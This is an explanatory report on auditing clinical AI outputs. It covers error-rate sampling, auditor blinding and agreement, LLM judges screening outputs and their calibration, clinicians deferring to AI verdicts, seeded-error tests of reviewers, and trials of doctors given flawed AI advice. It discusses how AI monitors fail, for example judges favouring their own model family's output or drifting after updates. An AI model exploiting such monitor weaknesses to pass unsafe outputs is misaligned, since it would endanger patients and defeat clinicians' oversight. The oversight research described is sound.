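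By the rule of three, a clean result in 1,700 cases puts the rate of significant errors below about 0.2%, which would be remarkably low, if the reviewers noticed and reported all of them. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* found major discrepancies in 6% of 1,250 CT scans, although a higher rate is natural there because it compared trainees' provisional reports with consultants' final ones. If even 1% of the randomly chosen cases had contained a significant error, the chance of seeing none would have been less than one in a million. Either the department was exceptionally good, or the reviewers missed errors or scored colleagues leniently. The 130 serious errors from the other process don't show which, because they could have come from a much larger number of scans.

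Radiologists may score their peers leniently. Lee and colleagues, quoted in Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization*, write that participants find scoring peers "awkward, anxiety-provoking, damaging to personal relationships" and potentially biased. Radiologists also have little reason to be strict with a colleague they expect to score them soon.

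Many departments have therefore moved to *peer learning*. ACR's *Peer Learning FAQs* describes this as a group activity in which professionals review one another's work, give constructive feedback and commit to improving. Staff submit instructive cases for discussion, and nobody gets a score. *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* reports that after one practice made the change, the average number of radiologists taking part each month rose from 5 to 35, and submissions rose from 3 discrepancies a month to 36 learning opportunities. A survey in AuntMinnie's *More radiologists embracing peer learning* found that over half of radiologists use peer learning in some form.

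These figures show that radiologists prefer to take part in peer learning, which is necessary for it to work, but they don't show that radiologists go on to make fewer errors. The 36 submissions aren't directly comparable with the three discrepancies, because a learning opportunity need not be an error. Staff also choose which cases to submit, so a department can't calculate an error rate from the submissions. A clinic reviewing AI outputs would do best to run both a random audit, with no individual scores, to estimate how often errors get through, and discussions of chosen cases to work out why.

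### Blinding, second auditors and disagreement

An auditor who sees that a physician accepted a draft may be inclined to agree, so it is better to have the auditor judge the draft against the chart before seeing the physician's decision. The auditor also shouldn't know the physician's name or whether the case came from a complaint. In the Polish audit, Macios and colleagues mixed in two other slides for every smear under investigation, so the pathologists couldn't assume that each slide came from a woman with cancer. Three pathologists read all the slides independently, and a result stood if at least two agreed.

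Auditors may also judge a decision by its outcome. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate the decisions AI systems made at each stage of a patient's stay. The raters knew the final diagnosis but saw only the evidence available at the time of each decision, and didn't know which system had made it. Auditors who checked only the final diagnosis would have passed every hospital case in which the AI reached an acceptable one, but 55.2% of those cases included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm.

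A second auditor helps to show how far the clinic can trust the first. Suppose two auditors independently read the same 200 messages and each marks 10 as wrong, but only six of these are the same messages. They agree on 192 of the 200, or 96%. However, two people who each picked 10 messages at random would agree on about 90.5%, simply because most messages go unmarked. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

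- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
- (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.58.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.58 suggests that the auditors need clearer criteria for what counts as an error.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both auditors missed. Suppose a senior physician confirms that all 14 marked messages are wrong. The second auditor found six of the first auditor's 10 errors, or 60%. If the second auditor found 60% of all errors, the 10 they marked imply a total of about 17, so both auditors missed about three. The real number is probably higher, because errors that are hard for one auditor to see are often hard for the other.

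Even near-perfect agreement between auditors doesn't prove that they are right. Utagawa and colleagues report a kappa of 0.98 between their observers, who were therefore consistent but could still have shared a mistake. In the routing study, all eight configurations gave the same label to 191 questions that human coders had labelled differently. Auditors trained in the same department could similarly share a blind spot, so some should come from elsewhere.

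An audit needs a way to settle disagreements between auditors. Chen and colleagues had three clinicians score each decision in a stratified sample and sent the decisions with high disagreement to senior physicians. They then weighted the results to represent all the cases, as in the hospital example above. A clinic with less time could have a second auditor read every message the first marked as wrong and a random share of those the first passed.

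A clinic that leaves disputed outputs out of the calculation will probably underestimate its error rate, because disputed messages are often the difficult ones. In Yorke, keeping only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed raised the default configuration's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, even though no labels changed.

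## Using AI to help with the audit

Because a large audit can take hundreds of hours, a hospital may prefer to have an AI model read everything while clinicians read only a sample. The model can help auditors find errors they would otherwise miss, but an error rate based on its verdicts can be badly wrong if nobody checks them.

### A model reads everything and clinicians read a sample

In a two-stage audit, a language model called the *judge* marks every output as probably right or probably wrong. Clinicians then check a random sample of the outputs it flagged and another of those it passed. Without the second sample, the hospital can't tell what the judge missed.

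Suppose the judge screens 10,000 outputs in a month and flags 800. Clinicians check 200 of the flagged outputs and find 50 errors. They also check 300 of the 9,200 that the judge passed and find three.

- Flagged: 50 ÷ 200 = 25%, and 25% of 800 is 200 errors.
- Passed: 3 ÷ 300 = 1%, and 1% of 9,200 is 92 errors.
- Overall: 292 ÷ 10,000 = 2.9%.

The judge's own figure of 8% was nearly three times too high, even though the judge missed almost a third of the errors. The number it missed is uncertain, because three errors in a sample of 300 passed outputs are compatible with about 20 to 270 errors among all the passed outputs.

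A hospital can make the same correction if clinicians have already measured the judge's accuracy on a separate, representative set of outputs. It needs the judge's detection rate (the share of wrong outputs it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs it flags). In this example they are 68.5% and 6.2%:

- error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)
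- (8% − 6.2%) ÷ (68.5% − 6.2%) = 2.9%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that a judge's uncorrected rate is generally biased and typically reported without a confidence interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler correction, which subtracts the judge's average error in a random sample. For example, if the judge flagged 40 of 500 randomly chosen outputs (8%) and clinicians found 15 errors, the correction would subtract 5 percentage points, giving 3%.

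The judge is most useful for finding errors to fix. Clinicians found 50 errors in 200 flagged outputs, but would have found only about six in 200 outputs chosen at random. The judge helps much less with estimating the error rate. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026), eight AI models judged one another's answers to exam questions. A judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed for a given precision in only 6 of 56 pairings, even under ideal assumptions. On a second exam that included images, no pairing did.

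In one study, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have required about four times as many human labels as a plain random sample. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that approved everything would have been nearly as accurate. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a similar result for workers' ratings of AI responses. Recalibration removed almost all of the judges' average bias, but adding their scores to the human ratings did not make the estimates more precise. Neither study was clinical, so a hospital would need to test this on its own outputs.

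Audit coverage should count only the outputs that clinicians read, even if AI screens all of them. In the example, clinicians read 500 of the 10,000 outputs, so the hospital should report audit coverage of 5%, not 100%, and report machine screening separately. The AI judge may also lack information that a clinician would look up. If it reads only the drafted reply and not the chart, it can't detect the error in the ibuprofen message.

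### Where a judge and clinicians disagree

In the study described earlier, Chen and colleagues used a two-stage audit as part of a procedure called ClinTraj. They replayed 300 cases: 96 admissions to a cardiology department in China, 96 cardiology admissions from the US database MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from the public benchmark ASCENT. Seven AI systems worked through the Chinese cases and four through the others. At each stage of a patient's stay, a system was given only the evidence available by then and recommended tests, treatment and whether to discharge the patient.

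A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, rated the potential harm of every decision from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and the researchers counted 2 or more as potentially unsafe. Clinicians then rated 300 of the 1,289 complete runs. A run is one system working through one case, so these 300 runs are not the same as the 300 cases. The sample was weighted toward runs that Qwen had flagged but included some that it had passed.

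The judge and the clinicians agreed moderately on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable (kappa 0.54) and least on potential harm (kappa 0.21). The judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians.

This greatly affects the study's main result. The 55.2% given earlier is the share of Chinese hospital runs with an acceptable diagnosis that also included an unsafe decision, based on the clinicians' ratings. The judge's ratings alone would have given about 75%. For the other two sources, the clinicians' ratings gave 76.2% (MIMIC-IV) and 39.6% (ASCENT). Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its hospital runs, made a potentially unsafe decision in 35.2% of those runs. The most common failure in the hospital cases was leaving out an urgent action.

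Changing the judge can also change the result. In a subset of the hospital runs, the main judge flagged a potentially unsafe decision in 98.0% of runs with an acceptable diagnosis, while GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 74.5%. A hospital that switched from the main judge to GPT-6.1 Sol without recalibrating could report a large improvement in safety even if nothing had changed for patients.

The clinicians' ratings are an imperfect standard too. In a pilot, ten raters who assessed the same 50 decisions agreed poorly on whether the potential harm was moderate or severe (kappa 0.16). The 23.5% therefore depends partly on who the raters were and how the study settled their disagreements. A hospital should agree on examples of moderate and severe harm before its auditors start, and expect some disagreement even then.

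### What happens after a correction

Chen and colleagues also tested how AI systems respond when someone objects to a decision. They stopped runs at the first error that needed action, then restarted them from the same point with different feedback. The feedback was either a bare rejection, which told the system only to reconsider, or a specific correction, which explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it. Clinicians rated the results for 150 errors without knowing which feedback the system had received.

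| Feedback | Original error resolved | New potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Specific correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection resolved hardly more errors than no feedback. Specific corrections worked about three times as often, but new problems followed them more often than they followed bare rejections. The difference was 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1), so the true difference could be small. Only 39.6% of the runs given a specific correction ended with the error resolved, a defensible decision and no new potentially unsafe problem.

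One possible explanation is that the systems kept relying on a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Claims that the current evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a specific correction and 13% after a bare rejection. A model drafted the corrections, and clinicians considered only 72% of them valid. Clinicians also confirmed only 84 of the 150 original errors, although the pattern was similar among those 84.

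The test measured how AI systems respond to replayed cases. Nobody received the recommended treatments, so the harm ratings describe what could plausibly have followed. Still, a clinic that sends a draft back to the AI with a correction should treat the revised draft as a new output, reviewing it again and making it separately eligible for audit.

### When auditors see the AI's verdict first

Clinicians' labels can correct an AI judge only if the judge hasn't influenced those labels. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment*, McLeod, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied ten licensed therapists who audited clinicians' intake notes at Headway, a US network of mental health providers. The auditors checked the notes against 13 criteria, such as whether a note covered the patient's history of self-harm. From August 2025, their software showed them Claude Sonnet 4's pass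 or fail recommendation on each criterion, with a short explanation, before they decided.

Average review time fell by about 8%, from 8.77 minutes per note to 8.06. The average pass rate rose by about 2%, but changes on individual criteria ranged from a fall of 35% to a rise of 35%. Auditors passed fewer notes on whether the treatment plan was evidence-based, and more on trauma history, self-harm history and history of harm to others. The large shifts occurred on criteria where auditors agreed with the AI at least 90% of the time.

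High agreement could mean that the AI helped. McLeod and colleagues point out that an auditor could easily overlook details of past trauma, which may be scattered through a note. High agreement could also mean that auditors deferred to the AI, the same automation bias that affects clinicians reviewing AI outputs. If the AI is wrong about 10 notes in 100, an auditor who judges every note correctly will agree with it on 90, while one who copies it will agree on all 100 and be wrong about 10.

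The study can't distinguish these explanations because nobody independently established the right answers. It also compared different notes from different months, so changes in the notes or in auditing practice could account for some of the shifts. The time saving is less certain than it looks because the same ten people did all the reviews, and the analysis didn't fully account for that.

A two-stage audit loses its purpose if clinicians simply follow the judge. In the earlier example, the hospital would then have seen no difference to correct and would have reported an error rate of 8% instead of 2.9%.

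### Searching signed radiology reports for missed findings

Software can also compare a radiologist's signed report with the image and flag possible omissions. The European Society of Radiology presents one such system in *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*. The system flagged 5,289 discrepancies across 25,104 chest X-rays, and radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant missed findings (0.1% of the X-rays), or about one for every 150 discrepancies. Most were lung nodules, collapsed lungs and consolidations (areas where fluid or other material fills the lung).

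A hospital can reduce false alarms by limiting what triggers an alert. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood) started with 12,412 CT scans that an AI tool had marked as positive. Its workflow raised an alert only if the radiologist's report disagreed with the AI's result and the radiologist had not engaged with that result. That left 46 scans, of which 26 (57%) were real misses. This filter can't find errors that the AI also missed, or errors that a radiologist made after engaging with its result.

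Disagreement between the AI and the report is a poor measure of radiologists' errors. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a UK trial, found disagreements on 28,261 of 93,326 chest X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and recommended action for 4,994, or 19%. The abstract gives 6,750, which appears to include the 1,756 X-rays that the experts never reviewed. Even 4,994 isn't a count of findings that radiologists missed, because in some cases the radiologist had reported the finding and the AI had missed it.

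Of 558 lung cancers in the trial, 53 were diagnosed after an X-ray that the radiologist had reported as normal but the AI had marked as abnormal. The median time to diagnosis for these patients was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both had found something abnormal. Some of the 53 cancers might have been detectable earlier, although the AI could have marked something other than the cancer.

Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, found that an AI tool disagreed with the radiologist's report on 546 of 650 scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. An experienced radiologist reviewed the disagreements and upheld the original report in all but two. If each disagreement had triggered an alert, almost every alert would have been a false alarm. The reviewing radiologist could see the original reports and may have been biased towards them, but this seems unlikely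 to explain such a lopsided result.

Using several AI tools doesn't remove the need to sample cases where the tools and radiologists all agree. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* examined 3,902 scans for bleeding inside the skull. At least one tool detected eight bleeds that two radiologists had both missed. But the researchers adjudicated only the 385 scans that a radiologist or tool had marked as positive, so they couldn't have found a bleed that all the radiologists and tools missed.

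Newer checkers do well in artificial tests. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, trained a small language model to compare a report with scores from an image classifier. It correctly judged whether the two matched in 98.5% of cases, compared with 80.5% for a system of keyword rules. Half the cases were mismatches, which the researchers created by pairing reports with other patients' scores. *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark for checking radiology reports, notes that earlier studies using both images and reports also relied mainly on artificial errors.

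Real errors are much rarer. If one report in 1,000 contained a missed finding and the checker wrongly flagged 1.5% of correct reports, there would be about 15 false alarms for every real miss. The actual ratio could be worse because the image classifier makes mistakes too.

### Keeping the audit independent

Auditors should record their own score before they see the AI judge's. The software can then show them the judge's score and let them change theirs, provided the log keeps both the original and the changed score. This saves less time, but it lets the clinic see how often auditors move their scores closer to the judge's. A second clinician who hasn't seen either score can check a sample of those changes. McLeod and colleagues also recommend delaying the AI's display and having a blinded reviewer settle disagreements.

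The judge should come from a different model family than the system it checks. Choi and colleagues list self-preference, a tendency to favour one's own output, among the known biases of AI judges. A model that wrongly approved ibuprofen in a draft may well approve it again as the judge. Models from different companies can still share mistakes, so clinicians need to keep sampling the outputs the judge passes.

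The hospital also needs new clinician labels at regular intervals, and whenever someone changes the judge, its prompt or the system it checks. Suppose an update raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 6.2% to 8%, while the true error rate stays at 2.9%. The judge will now flag about 9.8% of outputs. If the hospital keeps using the old rates in its formula, its estimated error rate will double to 5.8%, and managers may investigate a decline in quality that never happened.

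## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

An audit can show a hospital how often its AI is wrong. To judge the reviewers, the hospital also needs to know what they did with the wrong outputs and whether they left the correct ones alone.

### Catch rate and false-override rate

Every reviewed output belongs in one of four groups:

| | Reviewer changed or rejected it | Reviewer accepted it |
|---|---|---|
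| **AI output was wrong** | Caught error | Missed error |
| **AI output was correct** | False override | Correct acceptance |

Each row gives one measure:

- catch rate = caught errors ÷ (caught errors + missed errors)
- false-override rate = false overrides ÷ (false overrides + correct acceptances)

Someone has to fill in this table by comparing the draft, the final version and the chart, because the software can't tell from the buttons reviewers press whether an edit corrected an error. If the physician rewrites the greeting in the ibuprofen draft but leaves the advice alone, the log records a change, but the error still reaches the patient and counts as missed. The log also records a change when the physician adds a friendlier ending to a correct draft, but this isn't a false override because the draft is still correct.

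### Why the override rate is a poor substitute

The *override rate* is the share of all outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is cheap to calculate because nobody has to establish which outputs were wrong. Two services can have the same override rate and very different reviewers:

| Per 1,000 outputs | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 50 | 30 |
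| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 0 | 20 |
| **Override rate** | **5%** | **5%** |
| Catch rate | 100% | 30% |
| False-override rate | 0% | 2.2% |

Service A's reviewers catch every error. Service B's reviewers miss 70 of the AI's 100 faulty outputs and introduce errors into 20 correct ones, so 90 faulty outputs reach patients, only a tenth fewer than the AI produced.

Digital Health Canada's *CHIEF Executive Forum Clinical AI Toolkit* gives hospital leaders a library of measures for evaluating AI. It measures human oversight by the override rate and notes that a high rate may signal safety or usability problems. The library also includes the AI's error rate, but not the share of those errors that reviewers catch.

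A hospital with both of the toolkit's figures can at least calculate an upper limit on the catch rate. Reviewers can't catch more errors than they override outputs, so the catch rate is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. For Service B, the limit is 5% ÷ 10%, or 50%. A limit that low would show a serious problem, although the true catch rate is lower, at 30%.

### Indirect signals from the log

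Plenty of other data is easy to collect from review software. Biro, Pines and colleagues (2026), in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*, write that few vendors of AI scribes provide systematic evidence of how clinicians detect errors, and that vendors often monitor their products through use rates or engagement. Two of the five authors work for Suki, an AI scribe vendor, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry.

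**Time on screen** is most informative when it is very short. Nobody can read a 150-word draft in three seconds, so a physician who accepts one that quickly hasn't checked it. A long time is much weaker evidence that the physician did check, because they may have been on the phone. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* rejects interaction time as a measure of real oversight, since a reviewer may approve a draft uncritically after a long session, and an effective review may be quick. If a clinic sets a minimum time, staff can meet it by leaving drafts open while they do something else.

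**The share of drafts accepted unchanged** can expose a reviewer who accepts nearly everything. If 4% of drafts contain errors and a physician accepts 99.8% unchanged, that physician is missing at least 95% of the errors. But a perfect reviewer of the same drafts might accept 96% unchanged, so a high share isn't a bad sign in itself. A physician who dislikes the AI's style could change half the drafts and still miss every error, and staff who want to look attentive can lower their share with trivial edits, such as moving a comma.

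**The amount of editing** shows which drafts take the most work to repair, but an edit's size is a poor guide to its importance. Changing "you can take ibuprofen" to "you can't take ibuprofen" adds two characters and could protect the patient's kidneys. A reviewer might also rewrite a whole paragraph and leave the dangerous advice in. Reviewers could raise their scores on this measure just by pasting in a standard closing paragraph.

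**Source documents opened** is probably the most useful of these signals for the ibuprofen message. If the screen didn't show the woman's diagnoses and the physician never opened her chart, the physician could have caught the error only from memory. But opening a chart doesn't prove that anyone read it, since staff can click on every document and close it again. A physician who saw the patient yesterday may not need to open it. With AI scribes, the source is the conversation. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, point out that clinicians may have to check the note from memory, perhaps after several similar consultations.

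To measure **reviewer agreement**, the clinic gives the same drafts to two reviewers. If one rejects 8% of them and the other 1%, that suggests they apply different standards. But two reviewers who accept everything agree perfectly, whether or not the drafts contain errors. Cohen's kappa is undefined in that case, because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides by zero. Reviewers can also raise their agreement by conferring, or by copying the first decision if they can see it.

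All five signals are better used as reasons to look more closely than as performance targets. If a physician accepts drafts within seconds and never opens a chart, that is a reason to talk with them and audit a larger sample of their reviews. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning* lists surveillance of clinicians, loss of privacy, extra workload and defensive practice among the drawbacks of collecting these data.

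### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

One of the shortest published review times is for insurance claims rather than clinical AI. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the US health insurer Cigna uses to check the diagnosis on a claim against a list of diagnoses it accepts for the procedure. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, a company doctor signs the denial. According to internal records, doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials at once took 10 seconds.

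Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It said PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, applies only after the patient has received care, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. According to Cigna, the software matches codes and involves no AI or algorithms, and physicians can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna also said its medical directors review the claims that don't match, but Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, had told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed them. Cigna didn't give its own figure for review time in the reply.

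The lawsuit over the system is ongoing. In October 2026, the plaintiffs asked a California federal court to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

If the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctors can't have read the patients' files. But the figure doesn't show how many denials were wrong, because a denial signed instantly can still be correct under the insurer's policy. Appeals provide only a partial answer. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, appealed over a $350 vitamin D blood test, and an outside reviewer eventually found it medically necessary. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, and those who do may have unusually strong cases. A blind second reading of randomly chosen denials would have given a much better estimate of how many were wrong.

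*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a related problem in Cigna's other reviews. Debby Day, a medical director there until 2022, said she had found one file that named a newborn's mother as the patient and another that listed the neck instead of an injured hip. Either mistake could have led to a wrongful denial. Cigna's monthly dashboard counted cases and listed a "handle time" for each type, such as four minutes for a prior authorization. Day and others understood these times as limits, but Cigna said they were averages. Day said she asked how often appeals overturned doctors' decisions and nobody would tell her.

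In 2020 Cigna put Day on a plan that required her to raise her productivity score. The company called her a disgruntled former employee and said it expects thorough reviews and uses the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. Emails and a recorded call support her account of the pressure to work faster. The dashboard did not measure quality, so it is unknown whether she caught more errors than her quicker colleagues.

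### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A clinic can measure the catch rate directly by placing a known error, called a *seeded error*, in the review queue and recording what the reviewer does. Many airports test security staff in a similar way, using software that inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. Staff hardly ever see a real bomb, so managers can't judge them by the bombs they find.

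Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the inserted threat images also give staff regular feedback and make threats less rare, which helps because people more often miss things they seldom see. At many airports, under EU rules, staff who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again. At the European airport in the study, staff detected 88% of the inserted threats.

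That figure may not match their hit rate for real weapons. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for weapons inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for those inserted into bags. Staff who learn to recognise clumsy insertions could score well without getting better at finding guns. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the method useful because two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

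Researchers have used a similar technique in medicine, at least in the laboratory. For *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists' performance by visual search task*, they inserted lung lesions into CT images of healthy lungs and tested ten radiologists, who had given written consent. The images were made for the experiment, so a missed lesion couldn't affect anyone's treatment. In a working clinic it could, which is why seeding there needs stricter safeguards:

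- **Consent.** The clinic tells reviewers beforehand that it will seed errors and how it will use the results, and asks for their agreement. It doesn't tell them which drafts or which days.
- **Removal before release.** The software blocks every seeded draft from reaching a patient or a chart, even if the reviewer accepts it, and reveals the test straight after the decision. Someone checks each day that no seeded draft remains in the system.
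- **No added danger.** The clinic uses invented patients where it can, and keeps seeded errors out of stroke alerts and other queues where a test could delay urgent care.

*The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes a hypothetical case in which hackers add a false lung nodule to a patient's X-ray. The patient has an unnecessary biopsy, with a 5% risk of a collapsed lung, and the radiologist begins to doubt every image she reads. Seeded findings need to be removed after a test because one left in place could do the same damage.

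### What 42 catches out of 60 can tell a clinic

Suppose a clinic seeds 60 errors over three months and its reviewers catch 42. The catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 80%. If the AI produces 10,000 outputs in that time and 3% are wrong, there are 300 real errors. At a 70% catch rate, reviewers stop 210 and miss 90, even if they finish every review on time. Across the confidence interval, the number missed ranges from about 60 to 130.

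This calculation assumes that real errors are as hard to spot as the seeded ones. Preston and colleagues write that clinicians may notice an obvious invention in an AI-drafted note more easily than an omission or a subtle change in meaning. Suppose 30 of the seeded errors were wrong doses, of which reviewers caught 27 (90%), and 30 were omissions, of which they caught 15 (50%). If 80% of the AI's real errors are omissions and the rest are wrong doses, the expected catch rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%, and about 126 errors get through instead of 90. The clinic should therefore base its seeded errors on ones auditors have found in real outputs, and weight the results by how common each type is.

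Seeding also raises the error rate that reviewers encounter. Adding 60 errors to 10,000 outputs with 300 real ones raises the rate only from 3% to 3.6%. If the AI made only 10 real errors, the same 60 would raise it from 0.1% to 0.7%, and reviewers might become more alert than usual. Airports want this effect, and a clinic could also keep the benefit by seeding permanently. But if it seeds for one month and then stops, it shouldn't assume that the measured catch rate will last.

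Measuring individual reviewers takes far more tests. If six physicians each saw 10 of the 60 seeded errors, the interval for the catch rate of one who caught seven would be roughly 40% to 89%. The clinic couldn't fairly rank the physicians on such figures, let alone discipline them.

### Blind second reading

In a blind second reading, another clinician judges the original draft as a blinded auditor would. The clinic then compares this judgement with the first reviewer's decision and the final version. Because this method uses real errors, the clinic doesn't have to invent realistic ones or add anything false to the queue. It also measures false overrides, which seeded errors alone can't do.

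The main drawback of having second readers check a random sample is the amount of reading. At an error rate of 3%, they would have to check about 2,000 outputs to find 60 errors, which would take over 300 hours at 10 minutes each. They would also miss some errors, which would inflate the first reviewer's measured catch rate, as happened with rechecked cervical smears.

Clinics can seed reviewers' drafts with errors that second readers have found, which makes the test realistic. They can also seed a few errors in the drafts that second readers check, to measure how reliable those readers are. If second readers catch only half of the seeded errors, the clinic shouldn't treat their judgements as the truth.

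### Whether review is only symbolic

In a June 2026 *Lancet* Viewpoint, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review of clinical AI reassures more than it protects. They write that review "often collapses into superficial reviews and cursory approvals" (quoted in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026, *Who's really in the loop?*), and they blame working conditions that leave clinicians unable to question the AI properly. They also argue that AI can amplify existing inequities on a huge scale, and that oversight built around a single, supposedly neutral reviewer can't detect harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once.

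The Viewpoint's "often" is a claim about frequency, which argument alone can't settle. The next two sections give observed catch rates that bear on it. A clinic can also test the point about working conditions on its own reviewers. If they catch 80% of seeded errors in quiet hours and 45% in the busiest, Abulibdeh and colleagues are right about that clinic, and it needs more reviewers or fewer outputs to review.

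A high catch rate doesn't prove that reviewers are free to disagree with the AI. Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists authority to challenge the system as a separate condition from knowledge of it and time to assess its outputs. Seeded errors test knowledge and time fairly well but authority poorly, because rejecting a drafted message is easier than overriding a recommendation that a senior colleague has already endorsed.

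The argument about inequity is harder to answer with these measures. A clinic can calculate separate catch rates for different groups of patients, although 60 seeded errors are too few to divide among many groups. Some harms don't appear in any single output. Suppose the AI recommends follow-up in four weeks for one group and six weeks for another with the same condition, and either interval is clinically acceptable. Reviewers would be right to accept every output, and the clinic would find the pattern only by comparing the groups.

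The measures also depend on who decides what counts as an error. If the clinicians who write the seeded errors and do the second readings all tend to dismiss a certain group's reports of pain, they will mark a dismissive draft as correct. Asking patients from that group to help define errors would reduce this problem. Abulibdeh and colleagues want to go much further, with community-owned governance that can suspend a harmful system.

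The Viewpoint also proposes treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, and moving legal responsibility from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Measuring catch rates won't bring about either change, and it could work against the second if a hospital used the results to blame individual physicians. Preston and colleagues report research across industries suggesting that accountability doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. Reporting one catch rate for the whole service, and making the hospital's managers responsible for improving it, would be closer to what the Viewpoint recommends.

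Abulibdeh and colleagues add that in many poorer countries clinicians have so many patients that constant oversight is unrealistic and may even increase the risk. Seeded errors and second readings would take more of those clinicians' time, and finding a low catch rate wouldn't help a clinic that can't hire anyone. Such a clinic has to decide whether the AI is safe enough to use with little or no review, and not use it if it isn't.

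## Experiments on clinicians checking AI advice

Several research groups have given doctors AI advice about written patient cases (*vignettes*) and measured the doctors' performance. Some planted errors in the advice, much as a clinic might in its review queue. Doctors missed many of the planted errors, but in other experiments they did better with AI than without it. Most of the results are overall scores, so inferring how well doctors catch errors takes some care.

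### Flawed advice and trained doctors

Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan tested whether wrong advice still misleads doctors who have learned to be critical of AI. Their trial appeared in NEJM AI in 2026. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports on 44 doctors who took part between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases, using ordinary medical references and, if they wished, advice from ChatGPT-4o.

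Half of the doctors could see ChatGPT's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three of the six cases. Three physicians then scored the doctors' answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
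| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect on the three with errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap in first-choice accuracy on the flawed cases was about 29 points, and the doctors given flawed advice would have scored about 62% on them. That 62% isn't the share of errors caught, because a doctor could reach the right diagnosis without ever opening the advice.

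The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of training, but not whether the training helped, since all of them had it. The size of the effect also depends heavily on three particular errors. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, specifies subtle errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. More obvious errors would probably have misled fewer doctors.

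### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the lower scores may be the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. A doctor who hears a mistaken opinion from a respected colleague will also do worse on average.

The trial's design supports the objection. According to the registry entry, the researchers planned to measure automation bias as the difference in scores between the two groups. Both groups received AI advice, so the difference measures the harm done by wrong advice. It doesn't show whether the doctors believed the advice because a machine had produced it.

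To separate the two explanations, researchers could give some doctors the same flawed text but say that a specialist wrote it. Suppose errors lowered scores by 14 points when doctors thought the advice came from AI and by 5 points when they thought it came from a specialist. The extra 9 points would be evidence of automation bias. If scores fell by 14 points under both labels, the result would support Zwaan and colleagues' explanation. The experiment would also need correct advice under both labels, in case doctors pay more attention to one source. A group with no advice would show whether flawed advice leaves doctors worse off than having no AI.

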